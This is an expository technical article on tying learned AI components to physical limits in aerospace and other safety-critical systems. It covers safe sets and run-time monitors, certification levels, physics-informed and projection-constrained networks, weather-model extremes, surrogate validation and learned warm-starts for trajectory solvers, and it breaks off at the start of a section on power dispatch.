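# Grounding AI in physical constraints for aerospace and other safety-critical engineering

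## Learned components, physical limits and what a guarantee says

Grounding an AI system in physical constraints means tying its outputs to the laws that govern the machine it acts on, so that it does not command or predict something the machine cannot do or will not survive. This matters mainly in aerospace, cars, railways, nuclear power and industrial plants, where a wrong output can break a physical limit and kill people. Engineers in these fields are used to software in which one person wrote each rule and another checked it. A *learned component* is a part of a system that instead gets its behaviour from training on data. It is usually a neural network, which is a large formula whose coefficients an optimisation procedure adjusts until the formula scores well in training.

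Learned components have several proposed uses in aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, and finds it uncertain how they should be certified. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add perception in poor visibility and the prediction of good flight paths, which is relevant to route planning. Other researchers want to use a network to interpret camera images during landing. Design offices also use learned components as *surrogates*, which are fast approximations of slow physics simulations, such as those of airflow over a wing. Errors in a surrogate can affect an aircraft only through the aircraft's design.

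Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* what they call the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, which turns a satellite to face a chosen direction. They trained a network entirely in simulation and uploaded it to InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers describing the satellite's orientation, rotation, wheel speeds and magnetic surroundings, and returns three torque commands for the reaction wheels, the spinning masses that turn the satellite.

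The training of InnoCube's network ended before launch. The FAA (2024) distinguishes this kind of "learned AI" from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. The distinction matters for assurance because a proof about one set of coefficients no longer applies once they change.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Training typically minimises average error, which can be low even when the component does something dangerous. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. A small network receives a camera image from a flight simulator, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, and estimates how far the aircraft is to the side of the centre line and the angle of its nose to that line. The score is the sum of the two estimates'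 mean squared errors, so lower is better.

A network trained on afternoon images scored 3.3 on new afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. A network trained on all the lighting conditions together did much better at night, but it still scored 15.7, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 by day. Its pooled score over all 26,396 test images is about 6.4, which is well above its daytime scores and well below its night score.

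Sorting the tests by lighting exposes this weakness, but only because someone thought to check lighting. Rare errors are harder to find. Suppose the estimated sideways position were wrong by 30 m, more than half the width of a 45 m runway, for one image in ten thousand. That error would add 900/10,000, or 0.09, to the mean squared error, too little to notice beside a score of 3.3. Successive estimates can also imply physically impossible motion. The network handles each image separately, so nothing in it prevents two estimates one second apart from differing by 30 m sideways, a jump no aircraft rolling down a runway can make.

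Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well when they interpolate between the cases covered in training and to fail when they extrapolate beyond them. They therefore varied the simulated satellite during training, changing its resistance to rotation by up to 15% about each axis and the lowest and highest points of its orbit by up to 5 km. This widens the range in which the network interpolates, but the network may still fail outside that range. In *Computing on the Fly*, a report from a workshop on drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that a network may respect a constraint throughout training and violate it in a novel situation. This is expert judgement rather than a measured result, but the runway figures make it plausible.

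### A descending aircraft

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 50 m/s and can slow its descent by at most 9.81 m/s each second. The *plant* is the physical thing under control and its surroundings, which here are the aircraft, the air and the ground below. The *physics model* is the set of equations that predict how the plant responds to commands. Two equations are enough here. Height h falls at the sink rate v, and a full pull-up reduces v at the constant rate a = 9.81 m/s². The *limit* is that h must not fall below zero.

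A full pull-up takes 50/9.81, or about 5.1 seconds, to bring the aircraft level. Its average sink rate over that time is 25 m/s, so it loses about 127 m. In general the height it needs is

v² / (2a), here 50² / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 127 m.

An aircraft sinking at 50 m/s at a height of 100 m has not broken any limit yet, but it can no longer avoid hitting the ground. Even a perfect pull-up, with a net upward acceleration of 9.8 m/s², brings it to the ground at about 23 m/s. A controller that checks only whether the aircraft is above the ground detects the problem too late for any command to prevent the crash. It must instead keep the height at or above v²/(2a), where v is the sink rate and a is the maximum net upward acceleration. This minimum height grows with the square of the sink rate, from 32 m at 25 m/s to 510 m at 100 m/s.

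The *safe set* contains the states from which, according to the physics model, the aircraft can stay within the limit for all future time. Here a state is a pair of height h and sink rate v, and for a sinking aircraft the safe states are those with h ≥ v²/(2a). To see why, let m = h − v²/(2a) be the spare height. During a full pull-up, h and v²/(2a) both fall at the rate v, so m stays constant. An aircraft that begins the pull-up with m at zero or above therefore levels off at or above the ground, and can then hold its height.

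*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between a constraint set, which contains the states that break no limit now, and a safe set inside it that the system never leaves once it has entered. In the paper, each safe set is specific to a controller. In the same aircraft, a controller that pulls up at only 5 m/s² needs 250 m, so its safe set is smaller. The paper calls the largest safe set that any permitted controller could achieve the viability kernel. For this simple model at 50 m/s, the edge of the kernel is the 127 m margin.

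Safety is thus a property of the *closed loop*, the controller and the plant acting on each other over time. If the runway network estimates the aircraft's position wrongly, the resulting steering command is wrong too. That command moves the aircraft, so the camera takes its next picture from a different place. The errors may cancel or build up, and examining the controller alone, for example by scoring it on a fixed collection of images, is not enough to determine which will happen.

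All this holds only under certain conditions, which are written down in the *operational design domain*. For the descending aircraft, it might specify a maximum mass, a maximum sink rate and level ground. For a network trained on afternoon images, it would have to exclude night. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that an AI-based system performs its function within its declared operational domain. In EASA's scheme, that domain belongs to the whole system, and the learned part has its own design domain. EASA's guidance makes these definitions central but doesn't explain how to produce them, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, offers developers a method.

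### What a guarantee assumes

Every guarantee about a physical system has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". For the descending aircraft, the guarantee is that if the model, the readings and the timing are right and the ground is level, an aircraft that begins a full pull-up with at least v²/(2a) of height does not hit the ground. The proof shows that the property follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of a particular aircraft on a particular day. There are five kinds of assumption, and each can fail even if the proof is correct.

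Hobbs and colleagues say that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. For example, if ice or damage leaves the aircraft able to decelerate at only 8 m/s², it needs 156 m, and using the old figure would make it strike the ground at more than 21 m/s. Their remedy is a model that explicitly includes the uncertainty, which here could mean planning for any deceleration between 8 and 9.81 m/s², and so for 156 m.

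The guarantee also assumes that the sensor readings are correct. An altimeter that reads 20 m too high delays the pull-up until the aircraft has only 107 m of altitude left, and it hits the ground at nearly 20 m/s. Learned perception makes this assumption harder to support, because the reading may be the output of a network. Paul and colleagues, for example, have to assume that the system prepares camera images the same way in flight as in training and testing.

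The margin must also allow for computation time, which is easy to forget. A controller that runs once a second, as the one on InnoCube does, may react up to a second late. At 50 m/s, that delay adds 50 m to the margin, raising it to 177 m. The program on board must also compute what the analysed program computes, which is not guaranteed when engineers convert a network to run on a small flight computer. Paul and colleagues therefore want the network verified after training and again on the target hardware or a suitable stand-in.

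The 127 m margin also depends on the operating conditions, since rising ground invalidates it even if every instrument works. For learned components, Paul and colleagues accept that the foreseeable conditions are unbounded for most practical purposes, so a network can always receive an ordinary input unlike anything in its training and answer it wrongly. They expect a later component to catch some of these errors.

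The last element is the specification, the property that someone chose to prove. "Never reach the ground" works as a rule in cruise but not for an aircraft that has to land, and it also permits a pull-up into another aircraft. A system can satisfy its specification and still misbehave if the specification left something out, and checking the system against that specification will not reveal the omission.

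Engineers usually respond to doubt by adding margin. Allowing for the weaker pull-up, the late reaction and the altimeter error together gives 156 + 50 + 20 = 226 m, nearly 1.8 times the original figure. The larger margin forces the aircraft to avoid states that were in fact harmless, but the approach is respectable engineering. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on large aeroplanes, says manufacturers should identify and justify the assumptions behind a safety analysis. If they cannot validate a critical assumption, they should add conservatism or show that the conclusion is insensitive to it.

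### Failure classes and the one-in-a-billion figure

How much assurance a component needs depends on what happens when it fails. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives each an allowable average probability per flight hour. In aviation, a component also gets a *development assurance level*, a grade of required rigour from A to E, based on the worst effect a malfunction could have.

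| Failure class | Typical effect | Allowable probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew that can no longer cope reliably | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
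| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation British regulators made in the 1960s, during work on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a target of one in ten million for all such causes together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them. The result, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, is the target for each condition, not for the whole aircraft.

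The number is not sufficient on its own either, because the FAA also demands that no single failure be catastrophic, whatever its probability. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure. This matters for learned components such as the runway system of Paul and colleagues, which has three cameras, each with its own network. If all three networks came from the same training data, darkness could cause errors in all of them at once, and three copies would give much less protection than three independent instruments. A proposed check reports a failure when the three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles, so it would not detect a case where all three gave the same wrong answer.

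Development assurance levels exist because failure rates describe wear in parts much better than they describe design mistakes. Engineers can find such mistakes by exhaustive testing only in simple systems. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Neural networks fit this process badly. Paul and colleagues, who give their runway system level A, point out that engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them back to requirements. Testing cannot easily replace the process, because a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take impractically long to observe. Rules for learned components are recent, and EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

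### Where a constraint can act

Engineers can apply a physical limit to a learned component at four points, one of which is training. For the descending aircraft, a developer could add a penalty for every simulated state in which the aircraft is too low, so that the controller learns to avoid such states. This is a *soft constraint*, which makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

The limit can also act on the network's output. The simplest correction is a clamp, which replaces any command outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. InnoCube's network produces numbers between −1 and 1, which the software multiplies by the wheels' maximum torque, so no command can exceed what the wheels can deliver. This is a *hard constraint*, meaning that every output satisfies it. It applies only to the quantity it restricts, so an aircraft can still fly into the ground even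 if all its commands are within range.

In run-time assurance, a separate monitor tracks the state of the plant and intervenes before it leaves the safe set. For the aircraft, the monitor would compare height with v²/(2a), plus allowances, and order a full pull-up when the spare height ran out. InnoCube has a simpler version, called a "Safety Cage", which compares telemetry with preset limits. If the satellite behaves abnormally, the Safety Cage turns off the learned controller and leaves the satellite in a safe idle state. A satellite can usually idle safely, but an aircraft at 127 m needs a *backup controller*, a simple, trusted controller that flies the pull-up.

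The remaining point is a proof, made before the system enters service, that covers every state in a stated range rather than a sample. The calculation that spare height stays constant during a full pull-up is a small proof of this kind, for a one-line rule. To prove something comparable about a learned controller, a verifier has to bound the network's outputs over the whole input range, then show that the plant stays within its limits under any command inside those bounds.

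## Building physical laws into a learned model

A developer who knows a physical law can penalise violations of it during training, design the network so that it cannot violate the law, or correct the network's output afterwards. These methods differ in how strictly they enforce the law. They are used mainly in predictive models, such as those for the airflow over a wing or the output of a chemical plant. None of them guarantees a correct prediction, because many wrong predictions also obey the law.

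### A penalty in the training loss

The best-known soft constraint is the *physics-informed neural network*, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis described in 2019. Take the descending aircraft again. During a full pull-up its height obeys the equation h″ = 9.81, where h″ is the second derivative of height with respect to time, in m/s². Suppose a network ĥ(t) predicts the height t seconds into the pull-up, and the developer has altimeter readings hᵢ at n times tᵢ. Training then minimises the loss

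L = (1/n) Σ (ĥ(tᵢ) − hᵢ)² + λ (1/m) Σ (ĥ″(sⱼ) − 9.81)².

The first sum is the data error. In the second, ĥ″(s) − 9.81 is the *residual*, the amount by which the network violates the equation at time s. Software can compute ĥ″ because the network is a formula. The m times sⱼ need no altimeter readings, so the developer can choose thousands of them and use the equation to constrain the network between sparse measurements. The weight λ sets how much a violation counts relative to a data error. For airflow or heat, the equation also contains derivatives in space, but the loss has the same form.

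The trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so some residual remains wherever removing it would increase the data error by more than it would reduce the second term, as happens when the altimeter readings are noisy. Training also stops short of the exact minimum and checks the equation only at the chosen times. Because the second term is an average, it can be small even when the network violates the equation badly over a short stretch.

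Raising the weight on a penalty for breaking a physical law makes a network follow the law more closely but can make its predictions less accurate. In *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Baez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on equations for transport, waves and chemical reactions. In one variant, they added a penalty for errors in the total of a conserved quantity. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 100 reduced the average error in the total from 2.31 to 0.22 but increased the average relative error of the solution from 4.3% to 6.7%. They chose a weight of 10 as a compromise.

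In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025), Iftakher, Golder and colleagues add that penalties make the loss harder to minimise, and that small violations can build up when engineers connect several models in a chain. If each unit of a simulated chemical plant loses a little mass, the whole plant may lose a lot.

### Formulas that cannot break the law

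Some laws can go into the formula itself. If the developer knows the height h₀ and the sink rate v₀ at the start of the pull-up, the prediction can take the form

ĥ(t) = h₀ − v₀t + t²N(t),

where only N is a network. At t = 0 the last term and its slope both vanish, so the predicted path starts at the right height and with the right sink rate whatever N produces.

*Hamiltonian networks* apply the same idea to energy. In Hamiltonian mechanics, an energy function H of position q and momentum p determines the motion:

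dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

A Hamiltonian network learns H and derives the two rates of change from it, whereas an ordinary network would predict the rates directly. H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt), and substituting the two equations makes the terms cancel. The learned energy therefore stays constant whatever the network's coefficients are, apart from small errors from computing the motion in finite steps.

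The learned energy may still differ from the real energy. Suppose a network has learned gravity as 9.0 m/s² instead of 9.81. In its simulation, a ball dropped from 100 m conserves the learned energy perfectly but lands after 4.7 seconds instead of 4.5. The basic method also leaves out friction, which takes energy from an aircraft, and thrust, which adds it, so a developer has to model these separately.

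For fluids, the usual target is a *divergence-free* velocity field, in which as much fluid leaves every small region as enters it. In *Hard Constraint Projection in a Physics Informed Neural Network*, Horne, Jimack and colleagues (2026) obtain one in two dimensions from a network that predicts the pressure and a stream function ψ instead of the velocities. They compute the velocities as u = ∂ψ/∂y and v = −∂ψ/∂x. The net outflow, ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y, is then ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x, which is zero for any smooth ψ. This works only where the flow is divergence-free. Air compresses as it flows past an airliner at cruising speed, so the formula would exclude the true flow there.

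### Moving the output to the nearest lawful point

A *projection layer* leaves the network's formula alone and corrects its output. Suppose the laws are linear. They can then take the form Ay = b, where y is the list of outputs, each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one law, and b holds the required values. The task is to find the y′ that minimises ½‖y′ − y‖² subject to Ay′ = b. At the minimum the correction must be a combination of the rows of A, because any movement along the set of lawful points would only add distance. So y′ = y − Aᵀμ for some list of numbers μ. Substituting this into Ay′ = b gives μ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b), and therefore

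y′ = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b).

Here Ay − b is the violation, and the matrices in front of it distribute the correction across the outputs. The laws must be linearly independent, since otherwise AAᵀ has no inverse. The layer needs no iteration, and the developer can keep it during training so the network learns from the corrected outputs.

Suppose a pipe carrying 10 kg/s splits into two branches, so the two flows must sum to 10. The network predicts (6, 5), which sums to 11. With A = (1 1), AAᵀ is 2 and the violation is 1, so the formula subtracts 0.5 from each flow and gives (5.5, 4.5). These corrected flows obey the law exactly but are still far from the true flows, (8, 2). The second is more than twice its true value, and the correction increased the error in the first from 2 to 2.5.

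The pairs that sum to 10 form a straight line, and projection removes only the part of the error at right angles to that line. The squared error falls from 2² + 3² = 13 to 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. The remaining error lies along the line, where every point satisfies the law, so projection cannot reduce it. If the true values obey the linear laws, projection never increases the total squared error, but the reduction may be very small.

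The nearest point also depends on the units. If the developer had recorded the first flow in grams per second and the second in kilograms per second, almost the whole correction would have fallen on the second, giving about (6, 4). Another common method, in which the network predicts the first flow and the software computes the second by subtraction, gives the same result. Solvers that complete a learned plan extend this idea.

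### Nonlinear laws and inequalities

Many laws are not linear in the outputs. For example, the flow of one chemical in a mixture is the total flow multiplied by that chemical's concentration, and a network may predict both factors. The outputs that satisfy the law then form a curved set, and there is usually no formula for the one nearest the network's prediction. Iftakher and colleagues search for it iteratively in a method they call KKT-Hardnet, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, equations that normally hold at that nearest output.

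The method first turns each inequality g(y) ≤ 0 into an equation g(y) + s = 0, where the spare amount s may not be negative. The conditions then require that every law hold and that an inequality contribute to the correction only when its spare amount is zero. They also fix the direction of the correction, as in the linear case. Newton's method solves these equations together. It starts from the network's raw output, replaces the nonlinear equations with linear approximations, solves those, and repeats from the solution. In most experiments, Iftakher and colleagues allow up to 30 steps and aim for a violation below 10⁻⁶.

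A simpler iteration shows the principle. Suppose the law fixes the product of the two flows at 16 instead of their sum at 10. The prediction (6, 5) has a product of 30. Applying the linear formula to a straight-line approximation of the law gives (4.85, 3.62), with a product of 17.6, and a second round gives (4.70, 3.41), with a product of 16.03. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) use shortened steps of this kind and prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the output meets the laws to any desired tolerance. *DAE-HardNet* (2025) extends projection to laws that link a quantity to its rate of change.

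Nonlinear laws bring two problems that linear ones do not. First, the iteration may reach its step limit before the laws hold, so software that relies on the guarantee has to check the final violation every time. Second, the nearest point that satisfies the laws may be farther from the truth than the original prediction. Suppose the flows must have a sum of 10 and a product of 16, and the true values are (8, 2). Only (8, 2) and (2, 8) satisfy both laws. A prediction of (6, 5) is corrected to (8, 2), but a prediction of (5, 6) is moved to (2, 8), which increases its distance from the truth from 5 to 8.5. Iftakher and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that for nonlinear laws their method finds a point that satisfies the laws, but not necessarily the nearest one.

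### Whether lawful models are more accurate

Baez and colleagues compared a plain physics-informed network, one with an added penalty on the conserved total, and one with a projection layer. They tested them on five equations, using 100 data points for each one-dimensional problem and 1,000 for the two-dimensional one, and averaged the results over ten runs. Their layer corrects a total by adding the same amount to the solution at every grid point, and corrects a sum of squares, which can represent energy, by multiplying every value by the same factor.

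Projection reduced the conservation error by three to four orders of magnitude compared with the penalty. It also gave the most accurate solution in most of the comparisons, though by modest margins. One exception was the two-dimensional transport problem when the projection layer fixed the total of squares. The conservation error was 0.0000012, against 0.00084 with the penalty, but the relative error of the solution was 22.5%, against 8.6%. In two dimensions, training with projection took about 33 times as long as training the plain network, though training with the penalty was almost as slow.

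The layer also needs the correct total as its target. Baez and colleagues computed it from the reference solutions. In a closed system, an engineer could compute it from the starting state, but if fluid crosses the boundary, the engineer also needs to know how much.

Iftakher and colleagues tested networks that imitate a simulated distillation column separating two refrigerants, and networks that predict flows in a blending plant. The results depended heavily on whether the data obeyed the physical laws. The table gives the mean squared error on validation data, with the average violation of the laws in brackets.

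| Task in Iftakher and colleagues | Plain network | Penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, four linear laws | 0.00019 (0.0069) | 0.00065 (0.011) | 0.00015 (9 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Distillation, all six laws | 4 × 10⁻⁸ (0.24) | 0.087 (0.025) | 0.11 (2 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Blending plant, six laws | 68 (551) | 71 (29) | 92 (1 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Learning y = x² while enforcing y ≤ x | 0.028 (0.82) | 0.96 (0.008) | 0.99 (1 × 10⁻⁹) |

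With four linear laws, projection cut the error by 23% compared with the plain network. The simulated data obey these laws to about nine decimal places, so the laws give the network correct information. Adding a balance for each refrigerant raised the error from almost nothing to 0.11. Iftakher and colleagues suggest that a plain network, unlike the projected one, can match data that break the known physics. Their general conclusion that the method improves accuracy fits the first row and two small constructed examples, but not the other three rows.

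The last row shows an extreme case in which the constraint y ≤ x contradicts the data, because x² is larger than x everywhere between 1 and 2 except at x = 1. The projected network satisfies the constraint to about nine decimal places, and its error is close to 1.03, the average error of a model that always predicts y = x. A penalty with a small weight would have let the network violate the mistaken law to fit the data. A hard constraint rules this out, so engineers need better evidence for a law before they enforce it this way.

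A model may also satisfy a law exactly for only one set of points, because a computer cannot add up a flow at infinitely many. Liang, Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Stochastic Dimension Implicit Functional Projections for Global Integral Conservation in High-Dimensional PINNs*, show that the corrected total is exact for the points used to compute the correction, but that an error reappears when the same solution is evaluated at other points. A wing model could therefore match the required lift on its own grid but miss it on the structural engineers' grid.

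Horne and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem when they projected a network's output onto the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. They approximated the derivatives with differences between points 0.01 apart and tested the method on the regular trail of vortices behind a blunt body, using 500 data points. Projection did not consistently lower the error in the original equations, and the networks with and without projection predicted similar flows. The researchers suspect that the coarse differences and the way they split the equations into terms caused this. Their layer treats a product, such as a velocity times its own slope, as a separate number to adjust, so the adjusted terms may not belong to any single flow. The results are provisional but relevant to aerodynamics, which relies on these equations.

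Theory doesn't settle the question of accuracy either. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) compares several kinds of constraint layer and describes their convergence towards the true solution as less well understood than their ability to satisfy constraints, especially when the layer changes the network's output a lot.

### Extremes absent from training

Rare events, such as the most severe gusts, determine how strong an aircraft must be. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that AI models tend to fit common conditions closely and miss rare ones, because the training data contain few of them. Weather forecasting allows a large test of this claim because decades of data exist and extreme weather keeps breaking records. Forecasting networks learn mostly from data, while physics-based models solve equations of atmospheric motion.

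Early results on record-breaking weather favoured physics models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models with the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on heat, cold and wind beyond the local records of 1979–2017. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), the learned models mostly did better over all cases, but the physics model did better on the record-breaking ones. The learned models underestimated both how often records fell and by how much.

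Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute that this shows a failure to extrapolate. The three learned models each give a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error. If tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, a forecast of 39 °C has the smallest expected squared error, but it falls short of a 40 °C record. Even a perfect model of this type would therefore underestimate records. A single run of a physics model does not average the possible outcomes, so it may hit the record, miss it or overshoot.

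Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which forecast many possible outcomes. Over land in 2022, 39–45% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but only 9–17% exceeded every forecast in the learned ensemble WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so much of the gap arose because the physics ensemble's range of outcomes was too narrow. The learned ensembles still scored better overall on extremes.

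These records are relative to 1979–2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021, so its training data may have included precedents for some of them (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the record*). Van Velthoven and colleagues moved the baseline to 1979–2021 and measured the margin by which each new record exceeded the old one. Four learned ensembles still beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every margin and lead time. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin and lead time grew.

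This is good evidence that learned models do not always fail beyond their data, but it transfers poorly to aircraft. A temperature of 40 °C was new to London in July 2022, but the network was trained on data from the whole globe, which included such temperatures elsewhere. A new wing in a stall that no one has simulated or flown may have no such counterpart in the training data. The difference between the results for heat and wind also suggests that predicting one quantity well is little evidence that a model will predict another well.

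### Surrogates as evidence for an aircraft design

Adding physics to a surrogate does not reliably improve it, even under familiar conditions. In *Exploring Efficient Quantification of Modeling Uncertainties with Differentiable Physics-Informed Machine Learning Architectures*, Oddiraju, Penumatsa and colleagues (2025) used flight data from a small radio-controlled aeroplane. Their network adjusts the inputs of a fast, simplified aerodynamic model, which then computes the forces. With 900 samples for training and 100 for testing, this hybrid was about as accurate as a plain network but took 157 minutes to train instead of ten seconds. A version that also estimated its own uncertainty did slightly worse, perhaps because the simplified model predicts propeller thrust poorly.

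Before a manufacturer can rely on a surrogate's predictions of loads or aerodynamic forces, it has to establish how far they may be from the real values. Part of this is *verification*, comparing the surrogate with the simulation it replaces on shapes and flight conditions not used in training. The simulation needs checking too, for example by refining its grid until the answer stops changing. The comparison should include the worst errors as well as the average, because a structure fails at its highest load.

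Hard constraints can weaken this check. In the pipe example, the raw prediction (6, 5) had the wrong sum, which would have alerted an engineer to the error. The corrected prediction (5.5, 4.5) passes the check but is almost as wrong. Developers who use a projection layer should therefore record the size of each correction, since a large one indicates that the network's raw prediction was far from satisfying the constraint.

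*Validation* compares the predictions with measurements from a wind tunnel or flight. Verification cannot replace it, because a surrogate may reproduce its simulation perfectly, including an incorrect stall angle. The measurements must be separate from the training data.

The manufacturer can then combine the results into an error bound. Suppose that, throughout a stated range of speeds and angles, the surrogate stays within 3 kN of the simulation and the simulation stays within 5 kN of the true load. If the surrogate predicts 100 kN, the true load may be as high as 108 kN, and the structure has to withstand that. It is hard to show that these limits hold across the whole range, because tests cover only a sample of it. Conformal methods can turn test errors into a bound that holds for a chosen share of similar cases, but a bound for every case needs a proof about the network or about how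 quickly its error can change between test points.

The stated range also needs care because it includes combinations of inputs that the training data may not cover. Oddiraju and colleagues' aircraft model has six inputs, including airspeed, angle of attack and throttle. Dividing each into ten levels gives a million combinations, and 900 training samples leave almost all of them empty. A new case can therefore be within the range of each input and still be far from any data.

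Optimizing a design with a surrogate also tends to select for the surrogate's errors. An engineer who searches thousands of wing shapes for the lowest predicted drag will often pick one whose drag the surrogate underestimates, so the surrogate's error on that shape is likely to be worse than its average error. Engineers therefore usually run the full simulation on the chosen design and test it physically before treating the predicted figures as evidence.

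## Learned proposals checked by a solver or a simulator

A learned system can propose an answer that a physics-based tool then repairs or rejects, as when a full simulation checks a wing shape that a surrogate has picked. This works best where a good answer takes much longer to find than to check. Any guarantee comes from the tool, so the learned part can be wrong fairly often without making the result unsafe. But the tool enforces only the laws and limits built into it, and it works on the problem it is given, even if that problem is the wrong one.

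### A first guess for a trajectory solver

Astrobee is a free-flying robot aboard the International Space Station. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Flight Validation of Learning-Based Trajectory Optimization for the Astrobee Free-Flyer*, report a test on 13 February 2025 in which a neural network helped to plan its movements. A plan consists of states x₀, …, x_N, such as positions and velocities at successive moments, and commands u₀, …, u_N. The planner has to

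minimise Σ g_t(x_t, u_t)

subject to x₀ = x_init, x_{t+1} = ψ_t(x_t, u_t), and f_{t,i}(x_t, u_t) ≤ 0 for every time t and limit i.

The function g is the quantity to minimize, such as the control effort. The physics model ψ gives the next state from the current state and command, and each f expresses a limit, such as the distance to an obstacle.

Obstacles make this problem hard. A path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right may both be allowed, while a path midway between them runs through the obstacle. Problems without such gaps are called *convex*, and solvers handle them quickly and reliably. *Sequential convex programming* replaces the hard problem with a series of convex ones. Like the iterative corrections for nonlinear laws, it uses straight-line approximations, first around a guess at the whole trajectory and then around each new solution.

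D'Ambrosio, Silvestrini and Lavagna (2026) describe two further parts of the method in *Conditioned Sequence Models for Warm-Starting Sequential Convex Trajectory Optimization in Space Robots*. A *trust region* limits how far each round may move the trajectory, because the approximations hold only near the previous trajectory. In early rounds, penalty terms discourage breaking a limit without forbidding it, since the simplified problem may otherwise have no solution.

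Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 m from an obstacle's centre at (0, 0), and the guess passes through (0, 0.5). The limit is 1 − √(x² + y²) ≤ 0. Near the guessed point, the distance from the centre is roughly y, so the approximate limit is 1 − y ≤ 0 and the next trajectory must pass at y ≥ 1. A guess through (0, −0.5) would instead give y ≤ −1 and send the robot round the other side. The guess therefore affects the route as well as the number of rounds.

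Banerjee and Pavone's group trained a small network on trajectories the solver had already found. The network takes the start and goal states and returns a complete trajectory, which the solver uses as its first guess. The table compares matched runs with and without the network.

| Task in Banerjee and colleagues | Iterations without network | Iterations with network | Final cost without | Final cost with |
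|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight movement only | 2,096 | 2,357 | 0.6311 | 0.6326 |
| Movement with rotation | 634 | 254 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 | 0.5700 | 0.3902 |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 | 0.5844 | 0.6529 |

The network cut the iterations by 60% for movement with rotation and by half for familiar obstacles. It increased them by 12% for straight movement, where the ordinary starting guess was already close to the best path, and by 7% for unfamiliar obstacles. The network's only inputs are the start and the goal, so it cannot adjust its guess for a new obstacle. All the obstacles were virtual. The differences in cost came mainly from which side of the obstacle the robot passed on.

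Every trajectory in the test converged and was one the robot could fly, even when the solver started from a poor guess, because the solver applies the same dynamics and limits whatever the starting guess. A poor guess can slow the search or lead to a less efficient route, but it doesn't loosen the constraints the final trajectory must meet. However, D'Ambrosio and colleagues point out that sequential convex programming may fail to converge from an arbitrary start. Banerjee and colleagues observed that poor guesses slowed the solver without making the trajectories infeasible, but nobody has proved that this holds in general.

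A flight system also needs a rule for when the solver has not converged by the time the plan is due. The latest trajectory may satisfy the straight-line approximations of the constraints but still hit the real obstacle or require a motion the vehicle can't make, so the software should not fly it unless it passes a check against the original constraints. A sensible rule is to continue with the last accepted plan, provided that plan ends somewhere the vehicle can safely remain. Astrobee can stop and hold its position in the cabin, but the descending aircraft has no such place and must keep enough room for a backup pull-up. If its software allows the solver three seconds at 50 m/s, the aircraft must start with 277 m, which is 150 m to cover while the solver runs and 127 m for the pull-up. Every Astrobee run converged, so the test doesn't show how well such a rule works.

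### Repairing a power dispatch

Electricity grid operators solve a similar problem many times a day. They choose a *dispatch*, the output of each power station, so that supply matches demand, no line is overloaded and the cost is low. A neural network trained on past solutions can predict a dispatch almost instantly, but the predicted supply will seldom match demand exactly.
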